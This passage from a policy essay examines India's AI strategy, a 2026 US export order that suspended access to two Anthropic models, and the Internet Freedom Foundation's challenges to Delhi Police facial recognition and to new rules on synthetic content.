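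He has kept to this since. In August 2026 he told an economic policy conference that Western companies were preoccupied with bigger models and more chips and data centres, but that "infrastructure eventually gets commoditised". He meant that models and chips will become cheap and interchangeable, and the profit will move to whoever builds useful things with them. He thinks that for India, those useful things are services people can talk to in their own languages. IANS's *India poised to lead next phase of AI revolution* (2026) reports him as saying that India should not focus *solely* on frontier models, which is milder than his 2024 advice and leaves some room for the government's programme.

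On 13 October he went further and said nobody could control this kind of technology. According to IANS's *India will lead in how AI is diffused, delivered* (2026), he expected many more chips and a huge number of players, and said, "You cannot bottle this technology". He also said demand for companies like Infosys was growing and dismissed predictions of their doom as "disaster marketing".

The argument is based on Aadhaar and UPI. In both, a public or non-profit body built a cheap shared layer, and others competed to build services on it. With UPI, a customer of one bank can use another company's app to pay a shopkeeper who uses a different bank. Most of the benefit came from how people used these systems. If AI models become a similar layer, it hardly matters who makes them.

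But an Indian public authority runs Aadhaar and a bank-owned company runs UPI, both under Indian law, and nobody abroad can switch them off. American companies own many of the best AI models, and the Indian government has no say in who may use them. UPI also only partly supports the claim that many players will share the market, since two apps, Walmart's PhonePe and Google Pay, have handled most of its payments for years.

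### Samdub's criticism and the best reply

Samdub (2025), in *India as the 'AI Use Case Capital of the World'*, called the slogan hype that leaves out who owns AI and who would pay for it. Nvidia sells the chips, one company in Taiwan makes them on machines from one Dutch firm, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control most of the cloud. India could have more uses for AI than any other country and still depend on these companies.

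Samdub also did not find the startups that are supposed to build these applications. In a 2024 survey of more than 120 Indian companies working on generative AI, 70 per cent served only business clients, and agriculture was not among the top five fields. One venture capital report had described the poorest billion Indians as "unmonetizable". In 2023, Microsoft and IIT Madras launched Jugalbandi, a much-praised chatbot meant to explain government services in local languages, but by May 2025 its website was inactive and nobody had published figures on its use.

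Samdub traced the pattern to Aadhaar, whose promoters in the software industry had used the promise of financial inclusion to justify giving companies access to hundreds of millions of new customers. On this view, development is again the stated reason for a policy that mainly benefits people other than those it is meant to help. Chatbots provide neither the structural reform that farming, health and schooling need nor the mass employment that the country needs.

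Samdub's article seems to have drawn no direct reply, but others had already made most of the arguments that could answer it. Rajagopalan (2024) argued that a large, young country short of human capital has more to gain from AI than rich countries do, and must weigh the risks against that gain. *AI and India's National Interest*, from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, argued that rapid adoption matters more than whether the platform is local, and recommended supporting open-source models that Indian firms could adapt. One can add that the startups' lack of interest in poor people is a good reason for the state to pay, as it did for rural roads that private companies didn't build.

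The state has begun to pay for AI tools. Bhashini, the government's translation and speech service, covers more than 36 languages, and by August 2026 public bodies were using 20 AI tools from the Mission's competitions. This spending answers Samdub's point about the market fairly well, but it doesn't settle the question of ownership. It is also unclear whether the tools help people, because the government publishes counts of downloads and deployments but very little about whether farmers' harvests or patients' treatment improved.

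### The export order of June 2026

On the afternoon of 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign nationals, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening. Its other Claude models kept working. According to ThePrint's *AI bubble vs digital colonisation* (2026), the order gave no specific reason, but the company understood that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic considered the danger minor. Lawfare reported that the models came back on 1 July.

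In India, the order set off a public quarrel between Rajiv Malhotra, who writes books on Hindu nationalism and technology, and Mohandas Pai, a former chief financial officer of Infosys. The press usually places both men on the right. On X, Malhotra accused Pai and other industrialists of making millions "by renting Indian brains", and Pai called him a failure and an "economic refugee". They argued more coherently in separate interviews with ThePrint.

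Malhotra had been using one of the models when it vanished. He took this as proof that a country without its own large models risks a new colonisation, this time by the United States and China instead of Britain and France. He blamed IT billionaires who wanted quick profits, and both Congress and BJP governments. China, he said by contrast, had picked a dozen technologies twenty years ago and secured the supply chains for them. He also said that putting a data centre in Delhi makes no difference if foreigners own the data and hold the encryption codes, which bears directly on Mehta's argument about territory. The June order supports him, since it was based on the user's nationality and would have reached a server in Delhi as easily as one in Virginia.

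Pai replied that building models is a different business from IT services, much as a commercial bank is different from a venture fund. He divided AI into power, chips, cloud, models and applications, and thought India had real capacity only in power and applications. Frontier models cost tens of billions of dollars, and he considered worldwide investment in AI, which he put at $4 trillion, a bubble. He still thought dependence was harmful, and wanted Indian data under Indian law, large Indian-controlled cloud services, and a bigger government fund that would pay out faster, perhaps through the State Bank of India, alongside private money.

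Pai and Malhotra largely agree on the facts, since neither thinks India can build frontier models on its own soon. Pai makes the stronger argument about cost, and Malhotra the stronger one about risk, because a bubble could burst without reducing the American government's power to cut India off.

The worry continued after the order ended. In November Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of Sarvam who had earlier worked on Aadhaar, warned against relying on foreign models in Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). His company sells an alternative to those models. He shares Nilekani's emphasis on voice and Indian languages, but thinks India should own the underlying models.

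### Scale, and limits on the power that results

None of these people was answering Mehta, but each has a view on his question about scale. The Mission is small. Google alone is spending $15 billion on a data-centre hub in Visakhapatnam, more than ten times the Mission's whole budget. If the aim is to compete at the frontier, as Mehta's question implies, India does not yet have the scale to do it. The government's deal with chip suppliers also creates a kind of dependence that Mehta said little about. The government buys five years of chip time in advance, which protects the suppliers from weak demand at home, and it lets them sell abroad, where they may find better customers.

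Nilekani would say that India needn't win at that level. If models become cheap and plentiful, companies and the state can work together on applications, where a billion dollars can achieve a lot. The June order weakens his argument, because the US government had bottled the technology for nineteen days four months before he said that nobody could. The order matters less than Malhotra supposed, because customers could switch to other models the same evening. The danger would be much greater if Washington restricted several companies at once, or if an Indian hospital or payments system depended on a model that nothing else could replace.

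The government and Nilekani say much less about limits on the power they want to build. The government relies on regulators and on voluntary reports from companies. PIB (2026) contrasts shared compute with a system in which a few corporations decide who gets to innovate, but Reliance and Tata companies are among the suppliers, and officials choose the users. In his two 2026 speeches, as IANS reported them, Nilekani trusted competition to restrain companies and didn't discuss what should restrain the state. He is also an example of how close companies and the state can be, since he heads a government task force on reforming the national examinations.

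Malhotra asked the same questions as Mehta about who owns the data and who can read it, but Malhotra asked them only about foreigners. His only complaint about power within India was that policy circles wouldn't listen to his views. Pai feared that American intelligence agencies could use Mythos to break into Indian systems. An equally capable Indian model would give Indian agencies the same ability, and keeping the data in India would make their work easier.

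Srinivasan (2026), in *Why India Needs AI Sovereignty*, comes closest to combining the two concerns. He wants India to be a country that nobody can switch off and that its own citizens can trust. Judging by Mehta's 2016 column on Aadhaar, that trust would require a court or legislature that can say no to officials.

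## The Internet Freedom Foundation on rights and public scrutiny

The Internet Freedom Foundation devotes much of its work to getting courts and legislators to restrain officials. It grew out of SaveTheInternet.in, a 2015 campaign that Apar Gupta co-founded to defend net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. The foundation comments on draft rules, writes to ministries and police forces, and helps people who go to court, sometimes by drafting their petitions.

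The foundation also relies heavily on the Right to Information Act of 2005, which lets any citizen ask a public body for records. Someone whose request fails can appeal within the department and then to the Central Information Commission. *RTI to Delhi Police on Facial Recognition*, from Project Panoptic, the foundation's tracker of facial recognition in India, starts by asking which law or rule allows the police to use the technology. Tripathi and Jain, who both worked for the foundation at the time, write in *Explained* that in 2022 the tracker listed at least 124 projects that Indian governments had authorised.

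### Who ran the summit's events

On 15 February 2026, the day before the AI Impact Summit opened, Gupta (2026), in *India’s ‘AI Impact Summit’ Promises Little More Than Spectacle*, tested the government's promise to "democratize AI" by looking at who was running the 793 public events. Central and state government bodies helped organise about 40 per cent of them, and companies and industry associations accounted for another 35 per cent. He did not break down the remaining quarter or so.

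He also ran a "rough keyword analysis", which found that words such as "innovation", "productivity" and "scale" appeared throughout the programme, while "surveillance", "discrimination" and "caste" were mostly missing from the titles of the main plenaries. Chief executives had their own roundtable and political leaders their own plenary, but labour leaders and human-rights groups had nothing comparable.

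The counts support only the modest conclusion that the government and industry chose most of the subjects. They don't record what anyone said. A ministry may invite its critics, and a session titled as if it were about efficiency may turn into an argument about wrongful arrest. Counting by organiser also gives a workshop in a side room the same weight as a leaders' plenary. Gupta didn't explain how he counted events that a ministry and a company organised together. He also gave no comparable figures for the earlier summits, so it is hard to tell whether New Delhi was unusual, since any host government will organise much of its summit. The missing plenary is better evidence than the percentages because it concerns who could reach the heads of government.

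Other critics soon cited the analysis as evidence that the talk of democratisation had left little room for rights. They included Amber Sinha (2026) in *India’s AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity*, Mishra (2026) in *India’s AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility*, and Alanoca and Okolo (2026) in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*. These citations all refer to the same count, so they add no further evidence.

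Alanoca and Okolo, writing for the Brookings Institution, reported 600,000 participants, against just over 1,000 in Paris the year before. Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, was glad that people could attend without an invitation for the first time in the series. But she complained that civil society organisations had no place in the main discussions on the fourth day, when the heads of the big technology companies attended. The dates also clashed with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. The organisers had put her panel in a far-off room in the last session of the last day.

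Alanoca and Okolo do not include a reply from the government, but it could have pointed to civil society's role in the summit's preparations. IT for Change, an Indian civil society group, took part in three consultations held by the summit's working groups. Global Network Initiative's *GNI MAP AI Event Report* records that meetings the organization helped to convene were recognized as official satellite events. Some of the better-connected groups had a say beforehand but little access to the most powerful people during the summit week, so "exclusion" is too strong a word for what happened to them.

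Gupta's larger complaint, as he told Krishnan (2026) for *India's AI governance push takes center stage at summit*, was that the summit's design "treats global tech companies as equals to national governments". In Mehta's column, published the next day, companies attach themselves to the state, whereas Gupta saw the state inviting companies to help write the rules. He had also noticed that India's AI policy documents leave out policing and welfare, where a mistake can put someone in jail or deprive a family of its rations.

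### Facial recognition at protests in Delhi

The foundation has challenged the Delhi Police over facial recognition since the winter of 2019–20. In a police search, software measures a face in a photograph or video and uses the measurements to score its similarity to every picture in a database. An officer then picks the most likely match.

The police bought their facial recognition software in March 2018 to trace missing children, relying on a Delhi High Court direction in a case about such children. Later that year they told the court that it was only 2 per cent accurate, but they still began using it for other purposes. Inc42's *IFF Sends Legal Notice To Govt For Surveillance Using Facial Recognition* reported that the foundation sent a legal notice asking them to stop after reports emerged that they had used the software at a rally for Modi and had also filmed protests against a new citizenship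 law.

In October 2020 Anushka Jain, a lawyer at the Internet Freedom Foundation, sent Delhi Police five questions, including how accurate the system was, which databases it searched and whether anyone had assessed its effect on privacy. The police refused to answer, citing section 8(d) of the Right to Information Act, a section that doesn't exist. Section 8(1)(d) protects trade secrets, which Jain hadn't requested. In *Anushka Jain vs Delhi Police* (2022), the Central Information Commission found "no application of mind" in the refusal and gave the police three weeks to reply properly.

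The answers are dated 25 July 2022, twenty-one months after the request. Tripathi and Jain reported that the police treated a similarity score above 80 per cent as a positive match but did not say why they had chosen 80. The police called anything lower a "false positive" but might still pursue it if they found other evidence. A similarity score is not the probability that two pictures show the same person. According to The News Minute's *Explained*, the foundation also learned that the police had not done a privacy assessment before introducing the technology.

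By then the police had a new legal basis for the system, an order they had issued themselves. In 2025 the home ministry told parliament that the system operates under this Delhi Police order of 9 June 2022, which allows its use to identify "suspected individuals or known criminals".

The dispute grew much larger in the summer of 2026. On 20 June the Cockroach Janta Party, a satirical youth movement, began a sit-in at Jantar Mantar, a protest site in central Delhi, during an outcry over leaked exam papers. According to Rahim's *Writ Petition Under Article 32 of the Constitution of India* (2026), police brought a van called Ikshana that matched faces from live video, and some officers wore smart glasses that could do the same. In July the foundation wrote to the police commissioner and filed new information requests. According to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Global Freedom of Expression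 Columbia University Newsletter 30 July 2026* (2026), it wanted the police to stop live facial recognition, erase the protesters' biometric data and publish the rules they were following.

Rahim, a Communist member of the Rajya Sabha, filed his petition in the Supreme Court on 28 July. It rests on the court's 2017 judgment in *K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India*, which made privacy a fundamental right. The state may intrude on privacy only under a law, for a legitimate aim and by proportionate means. Rahim argues that a police order is not a law, and that the statute on taking biometric measurements covers people who have been arrested or convicted, and a few similar groups, but not members of a crowd. This is his best point, since requiring a law does little to protect privacy if the police can meet the requirement by issuing their own order.

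Rahim asked the court to bar facial recognition at peaceful assemblies until parliament passes a law allowing it. If the court will not do that, he wants it to require an assessment of the effect on people's data before each use. He also wants the police to name their databases and suppliers, and to let people find out what the police hold on them and apply to have it deleted. The foundation did not file the petition, but Rahim relies on a police reply of 25 July 2022 about the 80 per cent threshold, which is almost certainly the one the foundation spent twenty-one months obtaining.

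On 13 August the court agreed to hear the petition along with earlier ones on the issue, according to The Pioneer's *SC to hear plea against Delhi Police's facial recognition use at protest* (2026). The police responded five days later, Debayan Roy reported in *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests*. They said they had used the system only to find people with criminal records and had identified 2,873 of them between 20 and 26 July. The case was still pending at the time.

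That answer doesn't meet the objection, because the software has to scan everybody's face to find the people with criminal records. Those people also have a right to protest. The figure of 2,873 is impossible to judge without an error rate. Checking 10,000 protesters against 350,000 records, one published estimate of the database's size, would take 3.5 billion comparisons. If the software wrongly matched only one pair of faces in ten million (a hypothetical rate), it would still produce about 350 false matches for officers to catch.

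According to The News Minute, a 2019 *Indian Express* investigation found that one of the force's datasets held "rabble-rousers and miscreants" taken from footage of earlier protests. If the police still use a similar dataset, going to one protest can make a person a suspect at the next.

The government's lawyers have made a better argument in a separate case, which the student activist Aishe Ghosh brought in the Delhi High Court. The solicitor general, Tushar Mehta, told the judges that police routinely record protests to keep order and that hundreds of protesters film and post videos themselves. He called the petition "luxury litigation". He is right that nobody at a modern protest can expect to stay off camera. But police can search their records and arrest people, which a friend filming on a phone can't do. Pratap Bhanu Mehta drew this distinction in 2016 between what companies and the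 state can do with data.

A wrong match can do serious harm. The Pulitzer Center published a defence lawyer's account of a case from the 2020 Delhi riots, in which police had matched a defendant to a stone-thrower seen in profile from a distance. The lawyer said the two men were wearing different clothes.

The foundation wants more than Rahim does. It has joined Amnesty International and ARTICLE 19 in calling for a total ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance, according to ARTICLE 19's *India*. It has reason to doubt that a law would be enough, because parliament could authorise what the police already do. Litigation has also been slow. In 2021 the foundation helped S.Q. Masood, an activist in Hyderabad, draft a challenge to facial recognition in the state of Telangana. The News Minute's *No mass surveillance using facial recognition in Hyderabad, top cop tells HC* reported that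 the city's police commissioner denied that his force had linked the technology to its CCTV network and maintained that the technology was legal in any case. The challenge seems to have produced no final ruling.

### The rules on AI-generated content

The foundation has opposed the government over how it regulates AI as well as how it uses it. On 10 February 2026 the electronics and IT ministry published rules on "synthetically generated information", which took effect on 20 February, during the summit. According to Mondaq's *India's 2026 IT Rules Amendment*, the term covers sound, pictures and video made or altered by computer so that they seem real, but not routine edits such as camera filters. Platforms must label this material permanently. The largest must also ask users whether a post is synthetic and use technical means to check the answer, according to Chambers' *Government notifies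 Information Technology Amendment Rules 2026* (2026).

The same rules cut the time platforms have to remove content of any kind from between 24 and 36 hours to two or three hours, according to CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies.

The ministry cited deepfakes and misinformation, according to SFLC.in's *SFLC Initial Comments on 2026 SGI Rules* (2026). Its case is reasonable. A faked sexual video, or a false statement by a candidate on the eve of an election, can reach millions in an afternoon, and a platform with a day and a half to act may act too late. A label is also milder than removal, because the post stays up and viewers can judge it.

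When the draft rules came out in October 2025, the foundation warned of overbroad censorship, loss of privacy and a chilling effect on lawful speech, as CADE's *IFF issues initial statement on India’s draft information technology amendment rules, 2025* reported. The foundation objected again to the final version, which added sweeping prohibitions, according to NewsClick's *New IT Rules Violate Digital Rights, Undermine Constitutional Protection for Users* (2026). CCIA also complained that the ministry had consulted mainly on synthetic content and then changed the deadlines for all content.

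The foundation's argument about the deadline is stronger than its argument about labels. A platform can hardly establish in three hours whether a video is satire or whether an official's demand is lawful. It may lose its legal protection from liability for users' posts if it leaves up something illegal, but it loses almost nothing by deleting something lawful. Prateek Waghre of the Tech Global Institute told Krishnan that he expected more takedowns as a result. Mehta's account of how companies come to serve social control is missing a step, which a short deadline backed by liability could supply. Such a deadline works even on companies that object to the rule.

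Many officials can now send takedown notices through Sahyog, a home ministry portal that the government formally added to the rules in October 2025. Human Rights Watch's *India Proposed Rules to Expand Online Censorship* (2026) quotes the foundation's prediction that Sahyog would become "the primary censorship tool" because it is fast and involves no hearing or independent review. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression noted that during the July protests, the Delhi Police were reportedly looking for "objectionable, abusive, and offensive" posts, which need not be fake, and sending notices to platforms.

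Labels may also fail in practice. A further draft of 30 March would keep them visible throughout a video, but SFLC.in (2026), another Indian digital-rights group, pointed out that people can digitally remove watermarks. Someone forging a politician's voice probably won't label the recording in the first place, even though honest users will label their work.

### Mehta's explanation and Arundhati Roy's

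The foundation usually deals with one system at a time. It asks for the order that authorised a camera, or for the deletion of a set of photographs, and a judge can grant or refuse the request. Mehta's column doesn't propose anything a court could order, but it helps to explain why the foundation's progress is so slow. The police wanted the Ikshana van, an Indian company wanted to sell it, and a government that hopes for a strong domestic technology industry has little reason to oppose either of them.

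Explaining surveillance like the van's also doesn't require a theory as elaborate as Mehta's. The police only needed to buy cameras and matching software, with no need for a frontier model or an alliance with a company tied to its data centres. If the foundation won its case, it could stop the van without changing the relationship between the state and the largest AI companies.

But the foundation depends on laws that the government can rewrite. Gupta wrote that transparency activists think the data protection act of 2023 has "fundamentally weakened" the right to information, which the foundation had used to win its case against the police a year earlier. Mehta's account of why the powerful resist limits is useful here, because the government can weaken a law even after campaigners win cases under it.

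The novelist Arundhati Roy (2026) would probably find both of them too patient. In the subtitle of her 15 October essay, *Apocalypse Now and Then*, she calls AI "capitalism’s final destination". She blames profit and the race to be first, and mocks the AI executives who warn of human extinction and plead for regulation. She suspects these warnings add to their power and will help their companies' valuations. She says the executives are much less comfortable with critics such as Timnit Gebru, who lost her job at Google after refusing to withdraw a paper on the environmental costs and biases of large language models.

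Mehta, an admirer of Adam Smith, objects only to companies that escape competition with the state's help, not to capitalism itself. Roy's explanation fits the firms that sold the van and the spectacles better than it fits the police. The police were not seeking profit when they filmed the protesters, and they could have filmed them with equipment from a state-owned factory.
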